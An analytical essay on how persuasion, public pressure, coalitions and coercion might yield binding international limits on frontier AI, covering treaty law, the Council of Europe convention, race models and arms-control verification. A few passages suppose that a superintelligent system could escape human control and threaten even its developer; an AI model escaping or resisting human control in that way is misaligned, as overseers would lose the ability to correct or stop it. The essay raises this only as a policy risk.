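# Persuasion, Public Pressure, Coalitions and Coercion as Routes to Binding International AI Agreements

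## What a binding AI agreement is, and how to tell whether pressure worked

In an international AI agreement, governments accept common rules for developing or using artificial intelligence. Most such agreements so far are voluntary. Since 2023, some scientists, politicians and company heads have argued that voluntary rules are too weak for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and have called for limits that legally bind states. They worry about misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive work.

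Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, names three things an agreement could limit. States could ban particular uses, as the European Union's AI Act does with social scoring. They could regulate development, for example by requiring safety tests before release or notice to other governments before a large training run. Or they could control compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI, because officials can count, track and withhold chips. Banning uses is the simplest option, but it does little about a system that malfunctions in a permitted use, so anyone worried about loss of control will want rules on development or compute as well.

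Many people oppose binding AI agreements. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States leads in AI and would be foolish to bind itself, since rivals would use the restraint to catch up and states cheat when their security is at stake. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which competitors are unlikely to grant. Whether or not their conclusion is right, they have identified the practical problem, which is that a state that leads in AI, or hopes to, needs a reason to accept a limit.

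There are four main ways to give it one. In elite advocacy, insiders such as scientists, company heads and officials try to change what political leaders believe or want. In public pressure, citizens act on their own governments through opinion, protest, campaigns and votes. In coalition pressure, a group of states acts on the states outside it, by setting a norm or by putting those that stay out at a disadvantage. In coercive leverage, one or more states harm another economically or militarily, or threaten to, until it changes course. These overlap in practice. For example, Baker suggests that members of an AI treaty could deny chips to states that do not take part, which the members would probably call a coalition policy and a state cut off from chips would probably call coercion.

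### From proposal to law

A treaty gets onto the agenda when governments start to treat a problem as one that calls for common rules. Negotiators then work out a text and adopt it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for adoption. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text. Outside such conferences, every state that took part in the drafting has to agree.

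States then sign the treaty. Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but many important ones require ratification, a state's formal acceptance of the treaty as binding, often after a vote in its legislature. Signature is therefore often not the final step, though journalists often report it as one. Until a state ratifies such a treaty, its signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. In the meantime, signing does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

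Ratification by a single state usually binds nobody, because the treaty must first enter into force. The treaty's text sets the condition for that, typically a certain number of ratifications. The treaty then generally binds only its parties. A non-party is bound by a rule in it only if it consents or if the rule has also become part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law. If every state ratified a cap on frontier AI except the two with the most advanced developers, the cap would therefore be valid law but would not restrict those developers.

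The United Nations' Vienna Convention also restricts how states may obtain each other's consent. A treaty is void if a state secured it through a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. This rule mentions only force, so on its wording a government that joined because of sanctions or export controls would still be bound.

Baker notes that more than ten years passed between the first United Nations discussions of supervising nuclear material and the negotiation of the IAEA's founding statute. He doubts that states will have that long with AI.

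### Treaties, declarations and pledges

A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four conditions for a treaty: the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the document, and it is in writing. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong counts as a treaty despite its name. More often, diplomats use the word "declaration" for a political declaration, which announces aspirations without creating obligations, as the Rio Declaration of 1992 did. A voluntary pledge is looser still, because a government or company announces what it will do but remains legally free to stop. Leading AI firms made such pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024.

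Governments have understandable reasons to like the weaker forms. *Shaping the Future of AI* (K4DD, 2025), a summary of research on how states govern technology together, explains that non-binding texts are faster to adopt, easier to adapt, and attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. The recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, introduced in 2021 applies to all 194 of its member states. K4DD cites this wide adoption as a reason to rank the recommendation among the most effective instruments, at least in theory. That inference seems weak, because a government that plans to ignore a text has little reason to refuse it if there is no penalty for breaking it. A long list of adherents is therefore poor evidence of what they will do.

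### What exists in December 2026

The only treaty devoted to AI in general is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also mentions human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe, a committee began studying the feasibility of such a treaty in 2019, and a successor committee took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate it. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries took part alongside the European members. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), but China has not signed.

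Ratification has gone much more slowly. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed no other ratifications.

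That is well short of what the treaty needs. The text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires five signatories to ratify, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen member states have signed, but none had ratified as of 24 October. Once both conditions are met, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the treaty would not have become binding until 1 February 2027. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, even if more signatories have ratified since October.

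Even if the treaty were in force, its terms would limit frontier AI very little. It obliges parties to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks to them. But a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore mostly not cover training a powerful model inside a company's data centre. For private companies in general, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles,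 while Ukraine has opted for other measures. Any party can leave on roughly three months' notice.

Critics with quite different aims have complained that the convention is vague. SecurityWeek reported that Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law seriously questioned whether its principles could be enforced effectively, because they were so broad and full of caveats. McBride and Thierer, who want fewer treaties, also find the convention and similar efforts aspirational and unclear about implementation. The critics are right about the text, at least for frontier AI, because it sets no ceiling on compute or capability. For now, the convention's legal form is much stronger than its content, though it is a framework treaty and provides for further instruments, which could add stricter rules later.

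The AI summits, by contrast, have produced statements that address frontier risk more directly but have no legal force. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added another declaration and the company pledges. McBride and Thierer wrote just before the Paris summit of February 2025 that its organisers meant to start moving towards more binding requirements, but it ended in a non-binding statement that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 closed with a further voluntary declaration. China also refused a non-binding blueprint on military AI in 2024. Such refusals suggest that governments see some political disadvantage in signing even a text they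 could legally ignore.

The United States and China have no binding agreement limiting frontier AI, although the two governments discussed AI during 2026. In July 2024, Baker judged that binding rules were unlikely soon, given that year's tensions and both countries' reluctance to accept legal restrictions touching sovereignty or national security. That near-term forecast has held for more than two years. He also said that a sudden jump in capabilities or a serious incident could change the situation fast.

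### Five things a route can achieve

People who say that pressure "worked" may mean very different things. It helps to separate five results, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The issue reaches the agenda, and governments discuss it as something that may need common rules.
2. Talks start on an actual text.
3. States sign.
4. The states that matter sign, meaning those without which the limit would fail at its purpose. For frontier AI these are above all the United States and China.
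5. Conduct changes: a government or company does something, or stops doing something, that it would otherwise have carried on with.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The Framework Convention reached the agenda in 2019, went to negotiation in 2022 and has 21 signatories. At the fourth step, the United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has done neither. This record is hardly a failure, but it doesn't prove that states will accept limits on frontier AI.

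The convention's evidence is weakest on the fifth step, as the European Union's ratification shows. When it ratified, the Union declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies by implementing the AI Act. But that law dates from 13 June 2024, almost three months before the treaty opened for signature and nearly two years before the Union ratified. European companies may well behave differently because of the AI Act, but ratification cannot be the reason the Act exists. A state can join a treaty sincerely and comply with it fully without changing anything if it had already decided to do what the treaty requires.

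### Why the cause is hard to establish

The same problem affects every claim that one of these routes changed a state's position. To know whether pressure worked, we have to know what the state would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Governments also reach agreement because a war ends, a technology falls short of expectations or a new leader takes office. If a campaign was running at the time, its organisers will tend to credit it.

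Several routes are usually active at once. Baker recounts that during 2023 and the first half of 2024, OpenAI raised the possibility of binding international governance, a group of former politicians called The Elders asked for a treaty and a safety agency, Pope Francis urged a binding treaty, and the UN Secretary-General suggested a new global body. The first summits took place in the same period. Insiders may have persuaded ministers, or ministers may have responded to public alarm after the release of ChatGPT. The order of events fits either explanation. The alarm may also have moved the insiders, in which case ChatGPT's release led to both the advocacy and the summits.

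The success of coercion is also hard to measure because a threat that works early may leave no trace. This creates a selection effect, a bias that arises because the cases we observe are not typical of all cases. Suppose a large trading power privately warns ten governments that it will impose sanctions if they build a certain kind of data centre. Six drop their plans at once. Four go ahead and are sanctioned, and one of those four then gives in. A researcher who looks only at sanctions finds one success in four, or 25 per cent. Counting the private warnings as well gives seven in ten. But if four of the six governments that backed out early had already found the project too expensive, the pressure changed only three decisions in ten, so the first count understates the success rate and the second overstates it.

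Treaties raise the same issue, since the ones we can study are mostly those whose terms enough states found tolerable, and good compliance may partly reflect how little they required. Still, a case is more informative when a state accepts something it had publicly refused, soon after one kind of pressure rose and the others stayed flat, while similar states that faced no such pressure held out. Private records help most, because they can show leaders weighing a threat that never became public. Governments tend to keep those records closed for decades, so judgements about AI diplomacy in the 2020s have to rest largely on timing, public statements and comparison with older treaties.

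## When a state gains more from restraint than from racing

All four routes act on a government's comparison between what it expects from accepting a limit and what it expects from refusing. With AI, refusal may look very attractive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will want a very good reason to slow down.

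### The case for racing

The usual argument for racing treats the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The United States loses if it stops while China continues, and can win if it continues while China stops. China can reason the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this argument with points before rejecting it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work.) Two states that hold back get 3 points each, and two that race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

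McBride and Thierer add that American AI already strengthens cyber defence and the military. Quoting the economist Tyler Cowen, they argue that if China and Russia have no plans to stop, the United States has no real choice but to stay ahead. They also think that critics exaggerate dangers such as new biological or nuclear threats from AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected on similar grounds to an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. It noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, and warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

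In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, partly so that it could later give up some of that lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not start a war to prevent an American victory, and that Washington would choose to give up some of its lead for safety.

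These arguments are stronger against a pause by one state alone than against a pause by both. A joint pause depends on whether either state would want to race past a rival that had stopped, and the more a state fears losing control of the AI it builds, the less it would want to.

### A model with two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put that fear into a formal model. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban, but anyone can check their algebra. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine what they do:

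- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control (C) falls on both states. If C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how reliably the more capable state wins.
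- The safety level (s) is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A winner that raced therefore has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. P is 50 per cent at parity and 88 per cent when Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1.

A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed, which Roussel and colleagues call the race boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. The boost raises the racer's chance of winning from P to P/(P + (1 − P) × exp(−B)), where P is now that state's chance when both choose alike. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a lone racer at parity wins 82 per cent of the time. This is equivalent to moving the capability gap by 0.15 in the racer's favour.

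Each state's expected payoff is then:

(chance of winning) × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + (chance of losing) × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C]

The first half covers the cases where the state wins, either safely or with a loss of control, and the second half those where its rival wins. Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing and solving for C gives four thresholds. In the table, P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

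| | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Follower | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1 |

The "− 1" is there because a winner that loses control also forfeits the prize. A threshold can therefore be negative, in which case the state would pause even if a catastrophe did it no other harm.

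Depending on where C lies, the states end up in one of four situations:

- Both pause, because the fear of catastrophe outweighs the gain from racing.
- Both race, because it does not.
- They face a trust dilemma. Each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race, so both outcomes are stable.
- Only the leader pauses, and the follower races to catch up.

### A worked example

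Take two equally capable states with s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. One state's expected payoffs are:

| | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 |

When C = 1, a state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06), so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C = 2, a state no longer gains by racing if its rival has paused, and the states are in a trust dilemma. The change happens at C ≈ 1.6, above which a state will match a rival's pause even though the winner still takes everything.

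Pausing alone is much harder to justify, and makes sense only when C is above about 8.9. At parity, a lone pause cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and may lose control. Critics of a unilateral moratorium therefore have a good point, at least when the states are evenly matched.

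If the loser keeps more, both thresholds fall. With W = 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty (a higher σ) also lowers them, because extra speed then does less to secure victory. With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, they are about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about who will win.

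If the gap between the leader and the follower is 0.2, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1 again, the leader's thresholds drop to about −0.4 and 1.4, while the follower's rise to about 3.6 and 16.4. At C = 2 the leader pauses and the follower races. Racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader still does better by pausing (0.51) than by racing too (0.45), because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely.

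Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a lead makes it easier for the leader to slow down, but it also makes the follower harder to bring into an agreement. The trust dilemma disappears once the gap passes about 0.13, so none remains at this gap. The follower has to be far more frightened than the leader (C above 3.6, compared with 1.4) before both will pause.

### What each route would have to change

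Persuasion has to raise leaders' estimates of C, and at parity it has to do so in both governments. Suppose one government puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. The first would pause if the second did, but it would need a C of 8.9 to pause alone, so it races too. Scientists could therefore completely convince one government without changing what it does.

Persuasion also reduces how much trust a state needs. At parity, with W = 1 and C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. If C rises to 5, 20 per cent is enough. A frightened government can therefore accept much weaker verification than a mildly worried one.

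A state can reassure others by making its promise to pause more believable, or by convincing them that it would not use a victory to dominate them, which lowers W. At C = 2, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts the confidence a state needs from 79 to 42 per cent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure others in this way. Its options include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how an AI model should behave, and changing the internal rules on who may use powerful AI. A government that feared an American victory would probably want to see these safeguards working before it relied on them.

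Penalties lower the payoff from racing, and the size needed depends on whether the rival is racing or has paused. In the C = 1 example, a penalty worth 0.07 of a safe win is enough to stop a state from racing past a rival that has paused. If the rival is racing, the penalty has to be about three times as large, 0.22. For a government that values a safe win at $10 trillion, even the smaller penalty is more than $700 billion. That level would be hard to reach with sanctions or lost trade alone, so they seem more useful for tipping a state already close to its threshold.

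Public pressure can raise C, if voters convince leaders that the danger is real, or add a penalty for racing, if voters threaten to remove leaders who race.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy institute RAND, reaches a similar dividing line with a simpler model. Two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

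A country that accelerates past a cautious rival can therefore expect to gain (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, with A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.2, so both countries race if c is 1, but mutual restraint is stable if c is 2.

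The RAND report's title thus describes only one of its two cases. The report differs from Roussel and colleagues mainly on what a state should do when its rival is already racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, so holding back alone prevents nothing, and a country should always race if its rival does. Roussel and colleagues assume that holding back alone removes the danger whenever the cautious state still wins. That assumption is more plausible for a state with a large lead than for one level with its rival.

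Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue more boldly that the assumption behind racing is also a reason not to race. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would overwhelm even a nuclear-armed superpower. If so, rivals have reason to attack before anyone finishes building it, and a system that could defeat any army would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence could give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Even under control, they warn, it could give the people running it enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that informed, rational states face a trust dilemma.

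In the terms of the earlier model, Katzke and Futerman claim that W and C rise together. That seems right about how bad a loss of control would be, but they take no position on how likely it is. A government can believe that a loss of control would be ruinous and still race because it thinks its engineers will prevent it. A trust dilemma follows from their argument only with some estimate of that likelihood, or with enough weight on the risk of war.

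Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question W instead. The case for racing assumes that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They doubt that it would, because the losers could resist together and might catch up. This matters a great deal in the model. With W = 0.4, a state at parity would match a pause at almost any positive C, and would pause alone if C were above about 2.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship some powerful chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. If China isn't racing, an American race could push it to start, creating the rival that supporters of racing fear.

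Experts differ on W and C partly because they expect different things from the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts them into three groups. Some expect the first developer to keep control and dominate everyone else, which means a high W and little fear of catastrophe. Others expect superintelligence to escape control, so nobody wins. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power, which means a low W and a low C. McBride and Thierer estimate that the advantage is high and the danger is low. Racing is rational given those estimates, so anyone who wants to change their minds has to dispute the estimates.

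### How far to trust the model

The model's result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose from surveys of AI researchers. In one set of survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, while median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5 per cent. These figures concern how advanced AI might turn out, but do not measure how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger entirely.

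If the risk is 5 per cent and racing brings the same speed advantage as before, the threshold for matching a pause at parity rises from 1.6 to about 6.8, and at 1 per cent it rises to about 38. Someone who thinks the risk is small can therefore accept the model and still favour racing.

The model also treats the race as a single decision, while real governments can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can change speed at any time. The developers are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances steadily, and danger arises only when the more capable developer gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At moderate risk, both racing and restraint can be equilibria,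 and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

This model is built quite differently, so it is reassuring that it produces the same progression from racing through a trust dilemma to restraint. However, the follower looks much less threatening here. Since only the most advanced system creates danger, a follower can race to catch up without adding any risk, and both can then hold back together. The leader would lose its lead, though, and a government that values that lead for military reasons might refuse even if the arrangement is safe.

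Repetition does not guarantee cooperation either. Abraham and colleagues point out that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, states have no reason to cooperate in that round, therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a threat to race forever after a violation can deter both sides from racing. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. If leaders come to believe that AGI is a few months away, the threat becomes a much weaker deterrent.

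Restraint also depends on what states know about each other. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be easier to sustain when no one is sure who is ahead, since a state that knows it is behind is tempted to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They can both be right, because the first claim is about uncertainty over starting positions and the second is about violations that go unseen. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when risk is high and monitoring is poor, developers who would each stop if the other did can end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first. A 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, examined how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

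There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe moves of 1 step and unsafe moves of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Contrary to the prediction, participants chose unsafe moves about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent. Later analysis of 338 participants found that they were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had.

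The paper's title emphasises falling behind more than the data support. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control would affect everyone. Still, players' responses to an opponent's unsafe moves fit the trust dilemma well and suggest that raising the stakes may change behaviour less than the formulas imply.

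Real governments also have more than two options. They could slow down without stopping, an option that Roussel and colleagues leave for future work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States concentrate on resilience and countering hostile AI, however fast AI progresses. If these defences succeeded, they would lower W by making it less dangerous to lose the race.

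The assumption that each state acts as a single decision-maker is the most troubling one for a study of political pressure. In the United States, presidents, legislators, officials and companies each weigh C and W, and they have different interests. A president who faces an election within four years may care more about growth this year than about a catastrophe in ten years. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying around the supposed race with China comes from the technology industry, which has a stake in policies that favour rapid development. A treaty that serves a country's interests could therefore still fail because the people who decide on it would lose by it.

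### States that cannot win

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight. Most have little chance of building superintelligence first, so racing offers them almost nothing, but they suffer with everyone else if a leading state loses control of it.

The model can be extended to cover such a state. Take W = 0.7 and C = 2, and assume the state gets the same payoff as any other loser. It gets 0.30 if both leaders pause and about −0.05 if both race. It prefers a mutual pause at any positive C, whereas a follower with some hope of winning must greatly fear catastrophe to prefer one. But it also has much less influence, since its own restraint doesn't change anyone's chance of catastrophe. The model also ignores what a state loses by waiting, and a country that expects cheap AI to cure diseases or rescue its economy might not want to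 wait.

A middle power can also ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron wins, which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war in the process. It then has to respect its ally's independence, although the ally could no longer force it to. If the chances of these four things are 50, 85, 90 and 70 per cent, each given the ones before, the wager has about a 27 per cent chance of success.

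These percentages are only illustrative, and the wager looks much better to a government that does not expect superintelligence soon. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The Emirates used their capital and energy to bargain for access to advanced American models and a place in the Stargate data centre programme. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that countries outside the United States could gain a large share of AI's economic benefits if they can secure access to the best systems, so guaranteed access matters more than building a rival model.

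Other governments hope to control something that the leaders need, such as chips, energy or talent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* questions whether this would bring real independence if frontier models still need huge amounts of power, computing and capital. These governments could instead use the same assets to bargain for a limit on the leaders, and *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers join in a treaty for that purpose.

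The better a middle power's private deal, the more it risks by joining such a coalition. A government that depends on American models and data centres could lose access to both by pressing Washington to stop. It would also benefit from a successful agreement even if it stayed out of the campaign. Middle powers may therefore want a pause more than either leading state does, but still leave others to demand one.

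## Checking a rival without exposing yourself, and how long a pause can last

Two governments can both prefer a joint pause to a race and still fail to agree on one, because each needs to know that the other has really stopped. This requires verification, or ways to check each other's compliance, but states rarely let foreign inspectors go wherever they like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that inspectors who can find a hidden weapons plant can also learn how best to attack the country. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

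### Deals without inspectors

In their model, two states bargain again and again over something they both want. One of them could arm in secret, and the other watches it. If the watcher discovers the arming, it can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. Without inspectors it has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal on those terms can hold if and only if

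δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding arming or conflict.
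- k is the cost of one attempt to arm.
- W is what the arming state can expect from a conflict once it has its new weapons.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the watcher could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. A cheater loses the reward if caught, and also if the cheating succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons.

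Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 0.8 and W − V = 4. The temptation is then 0.16. If the watcher detects only one attempt in ten (τ = 0.1), the left side is 0.14 and the deal fails. If it detects half of them, the left side is 0.40 and the deal holds easily. The watcher needs to detect about 14 per cent of attempts for the deal to hold, so even quite poor detection can be enough. But this threshold rises quickly with the chance of arming successfully in one period. If that chance rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the watcher has to detect about 38 per cent of attempts.

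States should therefore find it easiest to limit weapons that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, which satellites cannot photograph.

### What inspectors add, and what they cost

Inspectors raise τ. If they learned nothing except whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state could respond to cheating at least as fast as it could respond to arming without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing.

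The difficulty arises when inspections also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict. A deal with inspectors has to meet a version of the first condition, with the higher detection rate, and also this one:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is what the watcher could get from a conflict while the other state is open to inspection. The right side is the total value of the dispute over all periods, which is 10 when δ = 0.9. The left side is the value of the current period plus what each state could get by abandoning the deal, the watcher by attacking and the other state by expelling the inspectors and arming.

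To continue the example, let W = 7 and V = 3, and suppose that the watcher could get 6.2 from a conflict before any inspections. If inspections raise that figure above about 6.8, no division of the benefits keeps both states in the deal. If catching cheating requires inspections that would raise it that far, the states cannot agree, even though both would gain from restraint.

A state can therefore have a good reason to refuse inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman also prove that without a deal, a state stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming, because secrecy still protects it if fighting starts.

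### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq is the most striking of the three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections to protect himself rather than an arsenal. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had reason to visit them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running his personal security. Almost all the visits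 Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and captured recordings show senior Iraqi officials discussing the danger. High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the inspections and there would have been no war. There is good evidence that Iraq would have accepted them. The claim that war would have been avoided is less certain, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam alone once satisfied about his weapons, and it had long been trying to remove him.

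The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, and states checked compliance without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers provided enough evidence. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought it would readily detect a large one.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had supervised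 Germany's disarmament after the First World War to their own satisfaction, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse them.

The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon them. Meanwhile, the powers kept building other weapons. An AI treaty could have a similar weakness if it limited chips, which are easy to count, but left companies free to compete to develop better algorithms.

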